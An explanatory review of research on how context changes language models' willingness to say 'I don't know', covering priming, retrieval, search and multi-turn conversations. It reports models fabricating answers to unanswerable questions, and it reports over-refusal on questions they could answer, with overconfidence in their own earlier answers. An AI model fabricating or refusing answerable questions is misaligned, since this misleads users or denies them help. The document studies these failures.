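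The correct capital ranked first throughout. Even with the distraction, it scored 7.69 points higher than the wrong one. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the correct capital was still roughly 2,200 times as likely. Entrainment can be large and still leave the answer unchanged when the correct answer is much more likely to begin with.

Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each type of fact, from 30 for national languages to 110 for companies and their products, and concluded that the heads were specific to the task. Zheng and Shi tested this by searching for 80 heads for each of 19 relations, such as sports and their equipment, and then removing each set on the other relations. They measured how much of the correct answer's lost lead each removal restored. A value of 1 means that the lead fully recovered, and a higher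 value means that it ended up larger than it was originally.

A set of heads found using a mixture of relations scored 1.46 on average, close to the 1.40 for sets found using only the relation being tested. The mixed set shared about 33 of its 80 heads with a typical single-relation set, compared with 6 expected by chance. Heads that the single-relation searches rarely selected scored only 0.08. Single-relation sets still worked best on their own relation and worst on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi conclude that a shared core of heads does most of the copying and that heads suited to particular relations contribute less. Their scores cover only the three-quarters of prompts in which the distracting fact did measurable harm.

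Liu and Chu also found shared heads in each of the six models they searched. Switching off 2% to 4% of a model's heads reduced entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11 on average, and lowered accuracy on questions without context by about two percentage points.

A common core of heads would make it easier to test whether copying makes a model less likely to abstain. An experimenter could ask about Orrelund after the forty questions, first with the shared heads on and then with them off. If the model abstained again only when they were off, copying would be a likely cause of the fabrication. If it still named a sport with them off, the cause would more likely be something else, such as a spreading signal of recognition.

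### What repetition adds

A prefix of forty questions about athletes will probably mention some sports several times. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed that a model's probability of repeating a phrase rises quickly as the phrase recurs in the context. In LLaMA-7B, an early Llama model, the probability of "A" after the words "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1 as the researchers repeated the sentence "Answer is A". Repeating sequences of random words had a similar effect.

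The effect appeared even when only two tokens stayed the same and random ones replaced the rest of the sentence. The first token still came to predict the second, more strongly with each repetition. When the two were adjacent, several repetitions raised the probability of the second from near 0 to about 0.4. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, with little difference between short and long gaps. Yan and colleagues attribute this to a regularity in ordinary text, which a model learns when it is trained to predict text. In the English Wikipedia, the more often a word has occurred in a passage, the more likely it is to occur again.

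A repeated layout may matter as much as a repeated sport. Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, which led it to reply with one of the four option letters. This tendency weakened greatly when they changed the option labels and the word "Answer:", but not when they hid the content of the example questions. They suggest that the examples steer the model away from other continuations, such as saying that it hopes it knows the answer. Similarly, if "Answer:" comes before a sport forty times, the model might become more likely to name a sport and less likely to begin with "Unfortunately", even if no sport appears more often than another. LLaMA-65B was a base model, though, so the layout did not have to overcome a trained habit of abstaining.

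Repetition can also change how true a model rates a claim. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, showed four models a simulated social media feed in which one statement appeared five times, then asked them to rate that statement and three new ones. Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B rated repeated statements as truer, especially those they had rated as doubtful, but GPT-5-nano did not. Qwen also rated the repeated statements higher on importance, interest and sentiment, so it may simply have rated familiar statements higher on everything. These results would apply if a document repeatedly called Orrelund a footballer, but they are less relevant to the forty questions, which never mention Orrelund.

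### Answers that never appeared in the text

An irrelevant text can also lead a model to an answer that the text does not contain. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed a statement that Honda produces the Honda Civic before a question about the original language of the film *A Secret*. Llama 3 8B answered "French" without the statement and "Japanese" with it. Cheng and colleagues call this class-based generalisation, meaning that the question determines the type of answer (here, a language) and the irrelevant text supplies the detail that selects one (Honda is a Japanese company).

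To see how common the pattern was, the researchers examined 500 candidate answers that ranked among a model's top three with irrelevant text but not among its top ten without it. Of these answers, which the text had moved up the ranking, 71% combined the right type of answer with an identifiable detail from the text. The overall effect on accuracy was small. Llama 3's accuracy fell from 47.2% to 43.1%, although its answer changed in 38.3% of cases. Accuracy does not change when a model switches from one wrong answer to another, so it is a poor guide to how strongly context influences responses to questions that the model cannot answer.

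One of their examples resembles the question about Orrelund. When asked which continent Alpha Island belongs to, the model first replied "Alpha". It replied "Asia" after a sentence about the Indo-Greek Kingdom and Buddhism, and "Europe" after one about the Swiss Council of States. The model seems to have lacked the answer and to have been primed by the irrelevant text to give a plausible one. Similarly, a page about Norwegian politicians might lead a model to say that Orrelund was a skier, so removing every mention of sport from a prefix would not rule out priming.

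### From a primed answer to a lost abstention

Entrainment could make a model abstain less often by making the commit-abstain margin positive. If "Unfortunately" again leads "Ice" by 2 points, a prefix that makes "Ice" ten times as likely relative to "Unfortunately" shifts the margin by 2.3 points, enough for the model to start answering. A hundredfold increase would shift it by 4.6 points. Effects of the size that Niu and colleagues measured could therefore overcome a narrow lead for abstention, but not a lead of 8 points.

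Their figures may overstate the effect here, because they come from words that were very unlikely to begin with. The name of a sport is already a plausible answer to a question about sport, so its probability has less room to rise. Chatbot training also reduced the damage from context in most of Liu and Chu's tests, and models that abstain reliably have had such training.

These studies mostly measure which answer a model prefers rather than whether it answers, which is the larger gap in the evidence. Many of their prompts are unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of China is", and "I don't know" would be an odd way to finish them. Zheng and Shi compare only the scores of the correct answer and the distracting one, so their results cannot show whether a model would abstain.

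Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, come closer to the right measurement. They tell a model to output "NO-RESPONSE" if a passage does not contain the answer to a question, and define the distracting effect of an irrelevant passage p on a question q as

DE = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p).

A value near 1 means that the model will almost certainly answer. But a model might answer because it already knows the answer and ignores the instruction, so Amiraz and colleagues use the measure to compare passages for the same question. The measure also doesn't compare answering with and without a passage, so it does not show that adding one makes the model less willing to say it does not know.

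### Whether "I don't know" primes abstention

If appearing in the context makes any words more likely, it should do the same for "I don't know". Suppose ten of the forty athletes were invented and the prefix gave "I don't know" as the reply for each. Entrainment and repetition would then both favour "I don't know" for Orrelund. The original prefix doesn't have this effect because it contains only answers.

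In line with this prediction, *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that models abstained more often on short factual questions when the prompt included more examples marked "UNANSWERED". Those prompts also used more cautious wording, so the examples may not explain the whole change. The paper also reports a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of abstaining on a question and its probability of getting it wrong. Across five models, the normalised difference between the most and least cautious prompts averaged 0.98 for the abstention rate but only 0.07 for the index. The prompts mainly made the models more willing to abstain, without making them much better at abstaining on the questions they would get wrong, although the index rose by 0.42 in one model, Gemma 3 12B.

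Other results suggest that copying is only part of the explanation. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, asked three models whether conclusions followed from given statements. With "Unknown" added to the options "True" and "False", the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Many of these were false abstentions, since without the extra option the models answered about 66% of the same questions correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

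Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. The extra option seems to have mattered because it gave the models a way to avoid answering, and one model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Entrainment makes even random words from the context more likely, but simple copying should also have raised "Unknown" when it was added to ordinary multiple-choice questions, where it had little effect. The forty questions about athletes do not include such an option.

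To separate copying from learning when to abstain, an experimenter could keep the number of "I don't know" replies in the prefix constant and have them follow the names of invented athletes in one version and famous athletes in the other. If the model is copying, both versions should increase abstention by about the same amount, on real and invented athletes alike. If it has instead learned a rule from the examples, the first version should increase abstention mainly on invented athletes and leave its answers about real ones, such as Serena Williams, unchanged.

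## What retrieved passages do to abstention

Many chatbots search for relevant text before they answer. A program called a retriever compares the user's question with a store of documents, such as Wikipedia, and the system places the closest matches before the question. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The passages are part of the prefix, like the forty questions about athletes, but the retriever picked them for this question and the model is supposed to use them.

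A retriever ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, not by whether they answer it. Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024) point out in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* that a retriever always returns its best matches, so the model receives passages even when nothing in the store contains the answer. A search for Tavish Orrelund's sport might return a list of Olympic goalkeepers and a page about a handball player with a similar surname. Both would be on topic without giving the model grounds for naming a sport.

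### Whether the passages contain enough to answer

To study what models do when passages don't contain enough information to answer a question, researchers first need to identify those cases. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if the information in it supports a plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The answer does not have to be true, so a passage with a mistake can still be sufficient.

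Human annotators labelled 115 pairs of questions and passages in this way. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched 93% of their labels, so Joren and colleagues used it to label about 1,450 more questions from three datasets.

Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less when given retrieved passages. The abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers suggest that having any context may raise a model's confidence and lead it to answer wrongly when it would otherwise have abstained.

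Gemini's fall in abstention from 100% to 18.6% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because most of it was probably warranted. The 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, and a model without an up-to-date source has good reason to abstain on those. The passages, taken from web pages that the dataset's creators had selected by hand, were sufficient for 77.4% of the questions. A model that answered all of these and abstained on the rest would abstain on 22.6%, not far above Gemini's rate. Even when the passages were insufficient, Gemini answered 41% of the FreshQA questions correctly, perhaps by combining the passages with what it already knew.

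Results for Mistral 7B, a smaller model, also show that the abstention rate alone is not enough to judge the effect of passages. Its prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, both with and without passages. On questions that require several facts, passages reduced its abstention rate from 29.8% to 11.8%, but correct answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8% and wrong answers fell slightly, from 63.6% to 59.4%.

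Models still answer too often when the passages are insufficient. Five models abstained on 50% to 73% of the insufficient pairs in the hand-labelled set and gave wrong answers on 15% to 40%. Joren and colleagues do not report how the models handled those questions without passages, so these figures cannot show whether the passages made the models less willing to abstain.

### What searching does to questions that have no answer

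For *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), Xie, Gopinath and colleagues at Apple assembled a test of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable ones ask for something nobody knows, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. Others rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The researchers matched these with answerable questions of similar meaning and length, so that the two halves would differ mainly in whether an answer exists.

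Nine models took the test with and without a search tool. They could search up to ten times per question, and each search returned three Wikipedia passages of about 100 words each. Searching raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the average abstention rate on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The 54.7% figure seems to be an error, because the nine models' individual rates without search average 53.6%, which makes the fall about 6 percentage points.

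Hermes 3 3B, a small open model, accounts for most of the average drop in abstention. With search, it went from abstaining on 60.8% of the unanswerable questions to 27.5%. Without Hermes, the average falls by only 2.5 points, from 52.7% to 50.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions still rises by more than 12 points. Eight of the nine models abstained less with search, but for most of them the effect is small. The grader was also a model, and it agreed with a human annotator on only 84 of 100 responses, so a difference of 2 or 3 points deserves caution.

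The fall in abstention also depends on the type of question. For the eight models other than Hermes, search made almost no difference on questions with unknown answers, where the abstention rate was 63.1% without it and 63.5% with it. It lowered abstention by about 4 percentage points on questions with false premises and on those with missing information. The question about Orrelund has a false premise, so it is of a type on which search lowered abstention.

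Individual cases suggest how this happens. When Xie and colleagues asked Kimi K2 for the coordinates of Atlantis, it replied that nobody had confirmed a location. After one search, it gave the coordinates of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania that some enthusiasts identify with the lost city. When Llama 3.2 3B was asked who was playing when the shooting started, it replied by asking which shooting the user meant. After a search, it described the killing of a guitarist at an Ohio nightclub in 2004. In both cases, the model seems to have stopped treating the question as unanswerable once it found something that fitted.

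When Xie and colleagues raised the number of searches that OpenAI's o4-mini could make from 0 to 19, its abstention rate on unanswerable questions fell slightly, from 52.3% to 46.3%. Its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving at about seven searches, so further searching reduced abstention with no gain in accuracy.

### Passages that say the answer is unknown

A passage can also give the model a reason to abstain, for example by stating that historians have never located Atlantis. Xie and colleagues sorted the unanswerable questions by how many of the retrieved passages gave such a reason. Six models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the passages did, and 16% to 20% of the time when none did.

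This contrast is large, but it does not show that the passages caused the abstentions. If many sources say that a question has no answer, the model probably learned this in training and might have abstained without the passages. To test the effect more directly, the researchers added ten documents per question to the document store, each explaining why the relevant information was unavailable. The average abstention rate rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. The researchers suggest that the retriever may have ranked the new documents too low, or that ordinary passages outnumbered them.

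Passages that give a reason to abstain are also rare. They made up only 13% to 22% of the passages that the models retrieved for unanswerable questions. People mostly write about what they know, so they don't write encyclopedia entries to record that there was never an athlete called Tavish Orrelund.

### When passages make models abstain more

Other experiments found the opposite effect. *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (Wen, Howe and Wang, 2024) tested six models on the same questions with the original passage, with no passage and with a random passage from another question. The prompts told the models to reply "Unanswerable" when unsure. In SQuAD 2.0, one of the datasets, each unanswerable question is paired with a passage on the same topic that does not answer it. GPT-4o abstained on 66.9% of these questions with no passage, 83.5% with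 the original passage and 99.8% with a random one. All six models abstained more with a random passage than with none.

With a random passage, GPT-4o also abstained on every question from the answerable half of SQuAD 2.0, although it had answered 60% of them with no passage. The random text appears to have raised the model's threshold for answering all questions, not only the unanswerable ones.

In a test from September 2026, Fasolino (*In RAG We Trust?*) gave Llama 3.1 8B three true but irrelevant passages before each question and told it to answer only from the context or reply "Not enough information". The model abstained in all 147 runs. When given no passages and told to use its own knowledge, it never abstained and answered 83.7% of the same questions correctly. The test used a compressed version of one small model and 37 distinct questions, mostly about well-known subjects, but such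 a uniform result is unlikely to be chance.

On-topic passages that don't contain the answer can also make a model abstain more often. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, selected passages that closely resembled a question but did not answer it. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 2.7% of questions with no passages and on 36.3% with ten such passages. When one of the ten passages did contain the answer, the model never abstained.

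About half of the abstentions prompted by unhelpful passages were on questions the model could generally answer unaided. Zhou and colleagues call this form of false abstention over-refusal. Their published rates imply that correct answers fell from 40% of all questions to 11%, while wrong answers fell only from 57% to 53%. The passages therefore made the model abstain more, but it misled users almost as often, and the answers it did give were less likely to be correct.

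### Is it a matter of topic?

These findings could be reconciled if related text makes a model more willing to answer and unrelated text makes it less willing. The most striking support comes from Abdumalikov and colleagues, who trained T5-XL, an older Google model, to answer questions from a passage and to reply "unanswerable" when the passage was random. They then tested it on passages that ChatGPT had written to discuss a question without answering it. For a question about who plays King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*, one passage praised the actor's performance without naming him. The model abstained on 98.0% of questions with random passages but on only 1.1% with related ones.

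However, the difference disappeared when Abdumalikov and colleagues added unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 to the training data. The model then abstained on 99.9% of questions with related passages and 98.3% with random ones. The first version had apparently learned to check only whether the passage was on topic, because that was enough to recognise every unanswerable example in its training data. Its 1.1% is therefore better evidence about the effects of that training than about how related text affects language models in general.

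In *I Don't Know*, Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026) found a weaker version of the same pattern in GPT-4.1. They adapted 30 questions from an existing benchmark into a multiple-choice test that included "I don't know" as an option. With a plain prompt, the model answered 22 questions confidently when given the complete passage, and 19 when the researchers removed the sentences that settled the question. With a passage from a different question, it answered confidently in only 6 of 120 runs across four prompts. Most of the questions concerned preferences or morals, such as whether witty jokes are better than slapstick, so these results are weak evidence about questions of fact.

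The abstention rates in the table, given as percentages, do not fit the explanation that a passage's topic determines its effect on abstention. If it did, on-topic passages should lower abstention compared with no passage, and off-topic passages should raise it. PubMedQA and BioASQ are sets of yes-or-no medical questions. The table includes only the PubMedQA questions for which the evidence is inconclusive, while the BioASQ questions have definite answers.

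| Study and model | Questions | No passage | On topic, no clear answer | Off topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, GPT-4o | SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | 66.9 | 83.5 | 99.8 |
| Wen and colleagues, GPT-4o | PubMedQA, inconclusive | 91.7 | 38.2 | 100 |
| Wen and colleagues, GPT-4o | BioASQ, answerable | 45.7 | not tested | 0 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Short factual questions | 2.7 | 36.3 | not tested |
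| Fasolino, Llama 3.1 8B | Well-known facts | 0 | not tested | 100 |
| Abdumalikov and colleagues, T5-XL, first version | Everyday search queries | not tested | 1.1 | 98.0 |

On-topic passages raised abstention on SQuAD 2.0 and in Zhou and colleagues' test, but lowered it sharply on PubMedQA. Off-topic passages usually raised abstention, but on BioASQ they reduced GPT-4o's rate from 45.7% to zero. Models given an irrelevant passage on BioASQ tended to reply "no", as if a lack of evidence for a claim showed it was false.

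### Something that can pass for an answer

Whether the model has a plausible answer available may explain abstention better. A yes-or-no question always supplies two, and a PubMedQA passage adds findings that favor one of them, even when those findings don't settle the question. When Zhou and colleagues selected passages that resembled the question but did not answer it, abstention rose.

The most direct test is *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026), which gave three models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights the same questions with different sets of passages. The first set held five passages that ranked highly in a search but did not contain the answer. Told to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. In the second set, one of the five passages had originally contained the answer but now gave a wrong name instead.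 For a question about who sang a particular song, Setiawan replaced the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer. With this set, the models answered 41.6% of the questions on average, ranging from 13.6% to 74.3% across models and datasets, and 63% of those answers repeated the false name.

All the passages in both sets were on topic, so topic cannot explain the difference. But the result is not quite erosion, because Setiawan's models trusted a false source too much rather than answering without any source. By Joren and colleagues' definition, a fluent passage that names the wrong singer is sufficient, so a model that trusts it has a reason to answer.

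The prefix about athletes falls between Setiawan's two sets. It contains plausible answers, such as "ice hockey", but does not link any of them to Orrelund. Abdumalikov and colleagues tested something similar with passages that mention the correct answer without discussing the question. One passage only described Jack Gleeson, who played Joffrey, walking through Dublin. The first version of T5-XL abstained on 68.1% of questions with such passages, 30 percentage points less often than with random ones. In many cases, then, the model answered when a passage merely mentioned the name, although the name was correct and the model may have recognised it from training. The version trained on data that included SQuAD 2.0 abstained every time.

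### How instructions and models confound the comparison

Many of these experiments change the instructions as well as the text, or use instructions that change what abstaining means. If a model is told to answer only from the context, it should abstain whenever the passages lack the answer, even if it could answer from memory. Fasolino's model followed such an instruction correctly when it replied "Not enough information" about the passages, though it could have answered most of the questions without them. Setiawan's prompts also restricted the models to the context. High abstention rates under such instructions are poor evidence that passages make a model more likely to abstain when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

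Instructions can also discourage abstention. The main prompt that Joren and colleagues used with passages required the reply to end with "The answer is:" and did not mention abstaining. In Wen and colleagues' study, two models hardly ever abstained on yes-or-no questions when told to answer "Yes" or "No", but abstained much more often when the researchers removed that instruction.

Prompt wording can affect abstention more than search does. Xie and colleagues told six models that a question might be unanswerable and that they could say "I don't know". The models' average abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by 10 points, from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell by 1.5 points. Search had lowered abstention in the same models by only about 2 points. Adding five worked examples raised the rate further, to 63.4%, but three of those examples ended in "I don't know",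 so copying may explain part of the gain. Asking the models to judge first whether the question was answerable gave a rate of 61.5%.

Such instructions have limits. In Setiawan's tests, an explicit rule about abstaining led models to answer fewer questions with misleading passages (41.6%, down from 58.2%). But they also answered fewer questions when every passage was sound (79.3%, down from 91.7%), and nearly half of those lost answers had been correct. Asking the models to reason step by step about whether the context was sufficient helped only slightly more, presumably because the misleading passages appeared sufficient.

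Models also respond differently to the same passages. The original SQuAD 2.0 passages made GPT-4o abstain more than it did with no passage, but they lowered the abstention rate of Flan-T5, an older Google model, from 96.3% to 85.0%. In Di Scala and colleagues' test, removing the decisive sentences barely affected GPT-4.1 but reduced Mistral Small 3.1's confident answers from 19 to 8. An average over several models can therefore hide opposite effects. Most of the models here are also small or well behind the leading ones of December 2026.

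### From retrieved passages to the forty athletes

Unlike with retrieved passages, nobody has told the model to look for Orrelund's sport in the forty questions about athletes. This probably removes the main reason irrelevant passages make models abstain. Wen and colleagues also tried adding a random passage after the original one instead of replacing it, and GPT-4o's abstention rate on the unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions fell by only 2.4 points. Irrelevant text seems to make models abstain more mainly when it replaces the expected evidence.

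An experimenter could check this by putting the forty questions before the one about Orrelund in two prompts, one telling the model that it must answer from them and one without that instruction. If the model abstained much more in the first case, the instruction would explain much of the caution seen in retrieval experiments. The second prompt would better reflect ordinary use, in which familiar material often builds up without anyone presenting it as evidence.

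Retrieval experiments also leave out two features of long contexts. Most use a few short passages, far less text than the very long document sets whose length itself might lead to fabrication. The passages also don't contain the model's own earlier answers, but in a separate test, Xie and colleagues found that a run of answerable questions earlier in a conversation made GPT-4o-mini less likely to abstain.

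## What earlier turns of a conversation do to abstention

A user could ask about the athletes one at a time and then about Tavish Orrelund, instead of putting forty questions and answers in one message. The context would contain nearly the same facts, but the model would have written the answers itself. The user could also dispute an answer or suggest another. A conversation can therefore change abstention in ways unrelated to familiar material.

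### After a run of answerable questions

The closest published test of erosion is a smaller experiment that Xie and colleagues ran alongside their comparison of models with and without search. They built conversations of one to nine turns, keeping the final question fixed and making the earlier questions all answerable, all unanswerable, or a random mix of the two. The results are for GPT-4o-mini with a search tool.

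GPT-4o-mini abstained less often on unanswerable final questions when answerable questions came before them. A mix of answerable and unanswerable questions lowered abstention by less. After only unanswerable questions, abstention stayed roughly level, rising slightly. All three kinds of history grew to the same length, so the number of turns cannot explain these results. The kind of question asked earlier made the difference, even though the location of the last football World Cup, for instance, gives a model no grounds for naming the winner in 2030.

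The model probably also abstained at different rates in the three histories. GPT-4o-mini abstained on 47.6% of the unanswerable questions when asked them one at a time. If it did the same in the earlier turns, it would have abstained in about half of its replies in an unanswerable history, about a quarter in an evenly mixed one, and very few in an answerable one. The model may therefore maintain its rate of abstention only if it has already abstained fairly often in the same conversation.

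Examples of abstention can instead make this model abstain more often. With Xie and colleagues' worked examples in the prompt, its abstention rate rose to 67.1%, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.7% to 67.5%.

Xie and colleagues suggest that earlier answerable questions bias the model towards attempting an answer. Each one might add a little evidence that the user expects an answer. Research on many-shot jailbreaking has developed this idea further. But answerable questions also tend to be about real people, places and events, so they fill the conversation with names the model recognises and words it could copy. The experiment does not separate the effects of these names and words from the habit of answering.

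Search also makes the result harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.83 searches per question on the questions it handled correctly. At that rate, eight earlier turns would add about 2,000 words from Wikipedia if the retrieved passages stayed in the conversation. After several searches that produced an answer, the model might also be more inclined to find one in the next set of results.

A cleaner experiment would turn search off and compare two conversation histories. In one, the model would answer questions about famous athletes, and in the other, about invented people, using facts the user had just supplied. Both would contain a run of correct answers, but only the first would contain familiar names. If both lowered abstention on Orrelund equally, having answered the earlier questions would be a more likely cause than the familiar names.

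GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and nobody seems to have published the same test on a newer model. The result is good evidence that ordinary questions answered earlier in a conversation can make one chatbot less likely to abstain, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in the leading models of December 2026.

### When the model has already given an answer

Models tend to be more confident in an answer when it is shown to them as their own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. They then asked it to choose again, either showing its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx". In some versions they added made-up advice attributed to another model.

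Without advice, Gemma never changed its first answer when that answer was visible. Its confidence in the answer was also 0.21 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, although it had received no new information about the city. When the researchers hid the first answer, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right. Across all the kinds of advice, Gemma changed 13.1% of visible answers and 32.5% of hidden ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed visible answers less often than hidden ones.

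Copying does not fully explain this. In a simpler task, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the substituted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answer. A model can evidently correct an obvious mistake attributed to it, but a fabrication about an unknown athlete would be harder to recognise.

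In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Six open models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on the measure of confidence. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

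The researchers did this for all four options of each multiple-choice question, including those the model would not have chosen. Because only one option can be correct, the four confidence ratings should add up to 100%. They added up to between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, and to between 198% and 315% when they appeared to come from the model. The wording may have affected the size of the effect, since one version of the prompt asked about "your answer" in the first case and "the answer" in the second.

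Both experiments concern an answer to the question the model is still considering. They suggest that once a model has answered that Orrelund played ice hockey, having given that answer will make it find the claim more credible. This would make a fabrication more likely to persist, but it would not explain why the model fabricated in the first place. The experiments also do not show that forty correct answers about other athletes would make the model more confident about Orrelund.

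Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, directly measured how an earlier turn affects abstention. They collected difficult research questions that a model had answered wrongly without any sources, then asked each one again with passages that were probably on topic but did not contain the answer. In one version, the assistant had also confidently given the model's own wrong answer in an earlier turn.

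Gemma 4 31B abstained on about 71% of the questions when it had only the passages. Adding the earlier answer lowered its abstention rate by 31.9 percentage points. It lowered the rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 6.7 points, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano hardly ever abstained with or without the earlier answer. These are recent open models, so the effect is not limited to GPT-4o-mini's generation.

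When Gemma stopped abstaining, it usually repeated the earlier answer. Of the 383 questions on which it had abstained, it still abstained on 190, repeated the earlier answer on 160 and gave a different wrong answer on 31. The other two responses failed. The 31 new guesses might mean that Gemma had become more willing to answer in general. However, the researchers took only one response per question in each version, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

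A prefix about other athletes contains no earlier answer about Orrelund, so it should not have this effect. The risk is greater in a long conversation that returns to the same subject. When the passages contained the correct answer, the earlier mistake reduced accuracy by 2 points or less in three of the four models, but by 16.1 points in Nemotron.

A model can also give an outdated detail that the user supplied earlier instead of abstaining. *TPBench* (2026), which tests methods for shortening conversations, uses dialogues in which the user changes a detail, such as the time of a booking. The researchers deleted the turns that contained the change and the correct answer, then asked the model about the detail. The model should have said that the information was missing, but it did so at most 1.3% of the time. Deleting those turns raised the share of replies that gave the outdated value from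 9.4% to 44.5% in one set of dialogues and from 6.2% to 48.4% in another. Deleting comparable but irrelevant turns made little difference.

Mistakes in earlier turns can also lead to further mistakes. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of difficult conversations, found that models fabricated more in later turns of tasks that required citations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later, and the researchers argue that models were building on their own mistakes. In coding tasks, however, models fabricated less in later turns.

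*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this explanation by inserting errors into the record of a model's earlier work. More errors made the model less accurate at turn 100, even when the model was large. The forty answers about athletes are all correct, so this mechanism gives no reason to expect a fabrication about Orrelund. The mechanism would matter more if the model had already invented facts about several obscure athletes without the user noticing.

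### Whether confidence rises with the number of turns

A long conversation might make a model more confident even if it contains no mistakes and nobody suggests an answer. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested this by asking three models a question and then four neutral follow-ups, such as a request to elaborate. Confidence did not rise consistently. It fell by 3.2 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.6, was flat in Gemini 3.1 Pro, and rose by 0.7 points in GPT-5.2, an increase indistinguishable from no change.

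Claude's confidence fell mainly on open-ended questions, from about 87% to 78%. On factual questions, all three models' confidence started close to 100% and barely changed. This is weak evidence either way, because each model answered only 15 questions in these conversations, five of them factual. It is also unclear how Harshavardhan measured confidence at every turn, since the follow-up question about confidence appeared only once per conversation.

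Adding a turn that contains no information is a better way to isolate the effect of extra turns. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, using guessing games in which each turn gives a model another clue, for example about a city. They replaced a clue with an empty exchange, such as asking whether a hint was valid and replying "Yes". If a model's confidence reflects the information it has, it should rise after a real clue but not after an empty exchange.

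How well the models met this standard depended on how the researchers measured confidence. The most successful method was to ask whether the clues so far left only one possible answer, which distinguished real clues from filler better than the usual methods. The usual methods were also badly calibrated. In the city game, Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 66 percentage points. Its accuracy averaged 19%, so the gap was almost entirely overconfidence.

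In the same study, presenting the clues as a single summary instead of a conversation changed accuracy little but confidence a lot. Forty questions in one message may therefore affect a model differently from forty turns, even if the facts are the same. But the game prompts told the models to give their best guess if unsure, so the results don't show whether either format would reduce abstention.

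Neutral turns can still affect newer models in other ways. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), adding clarifications that changed neither the task nor the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 4.4 percentage points. Accuracy fell in all eight models tested, including GPT-5.6. However, a model could become less accurate while remaining just as willing to say it does not know, so the drop in accuracy does not by itself show a drop in abstention.

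### When the user suggests an answer

Users often suggest answers. After a model abstains on a question about Orrelund, for example, the user might ask, "Could it have been handball?" This could reasonably affect the model's confidence if the user seems to know something, but models often give suggestions too much weight.

In the latitude experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma how often the invented adviser was correct, which allowed them to calculate how much its confidence should change. Suppose the model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other one. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should become

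(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

so it should keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have. In this example, that would bring it down to 0.37, and the model would switch. Supporting advice had close to the correct effect.

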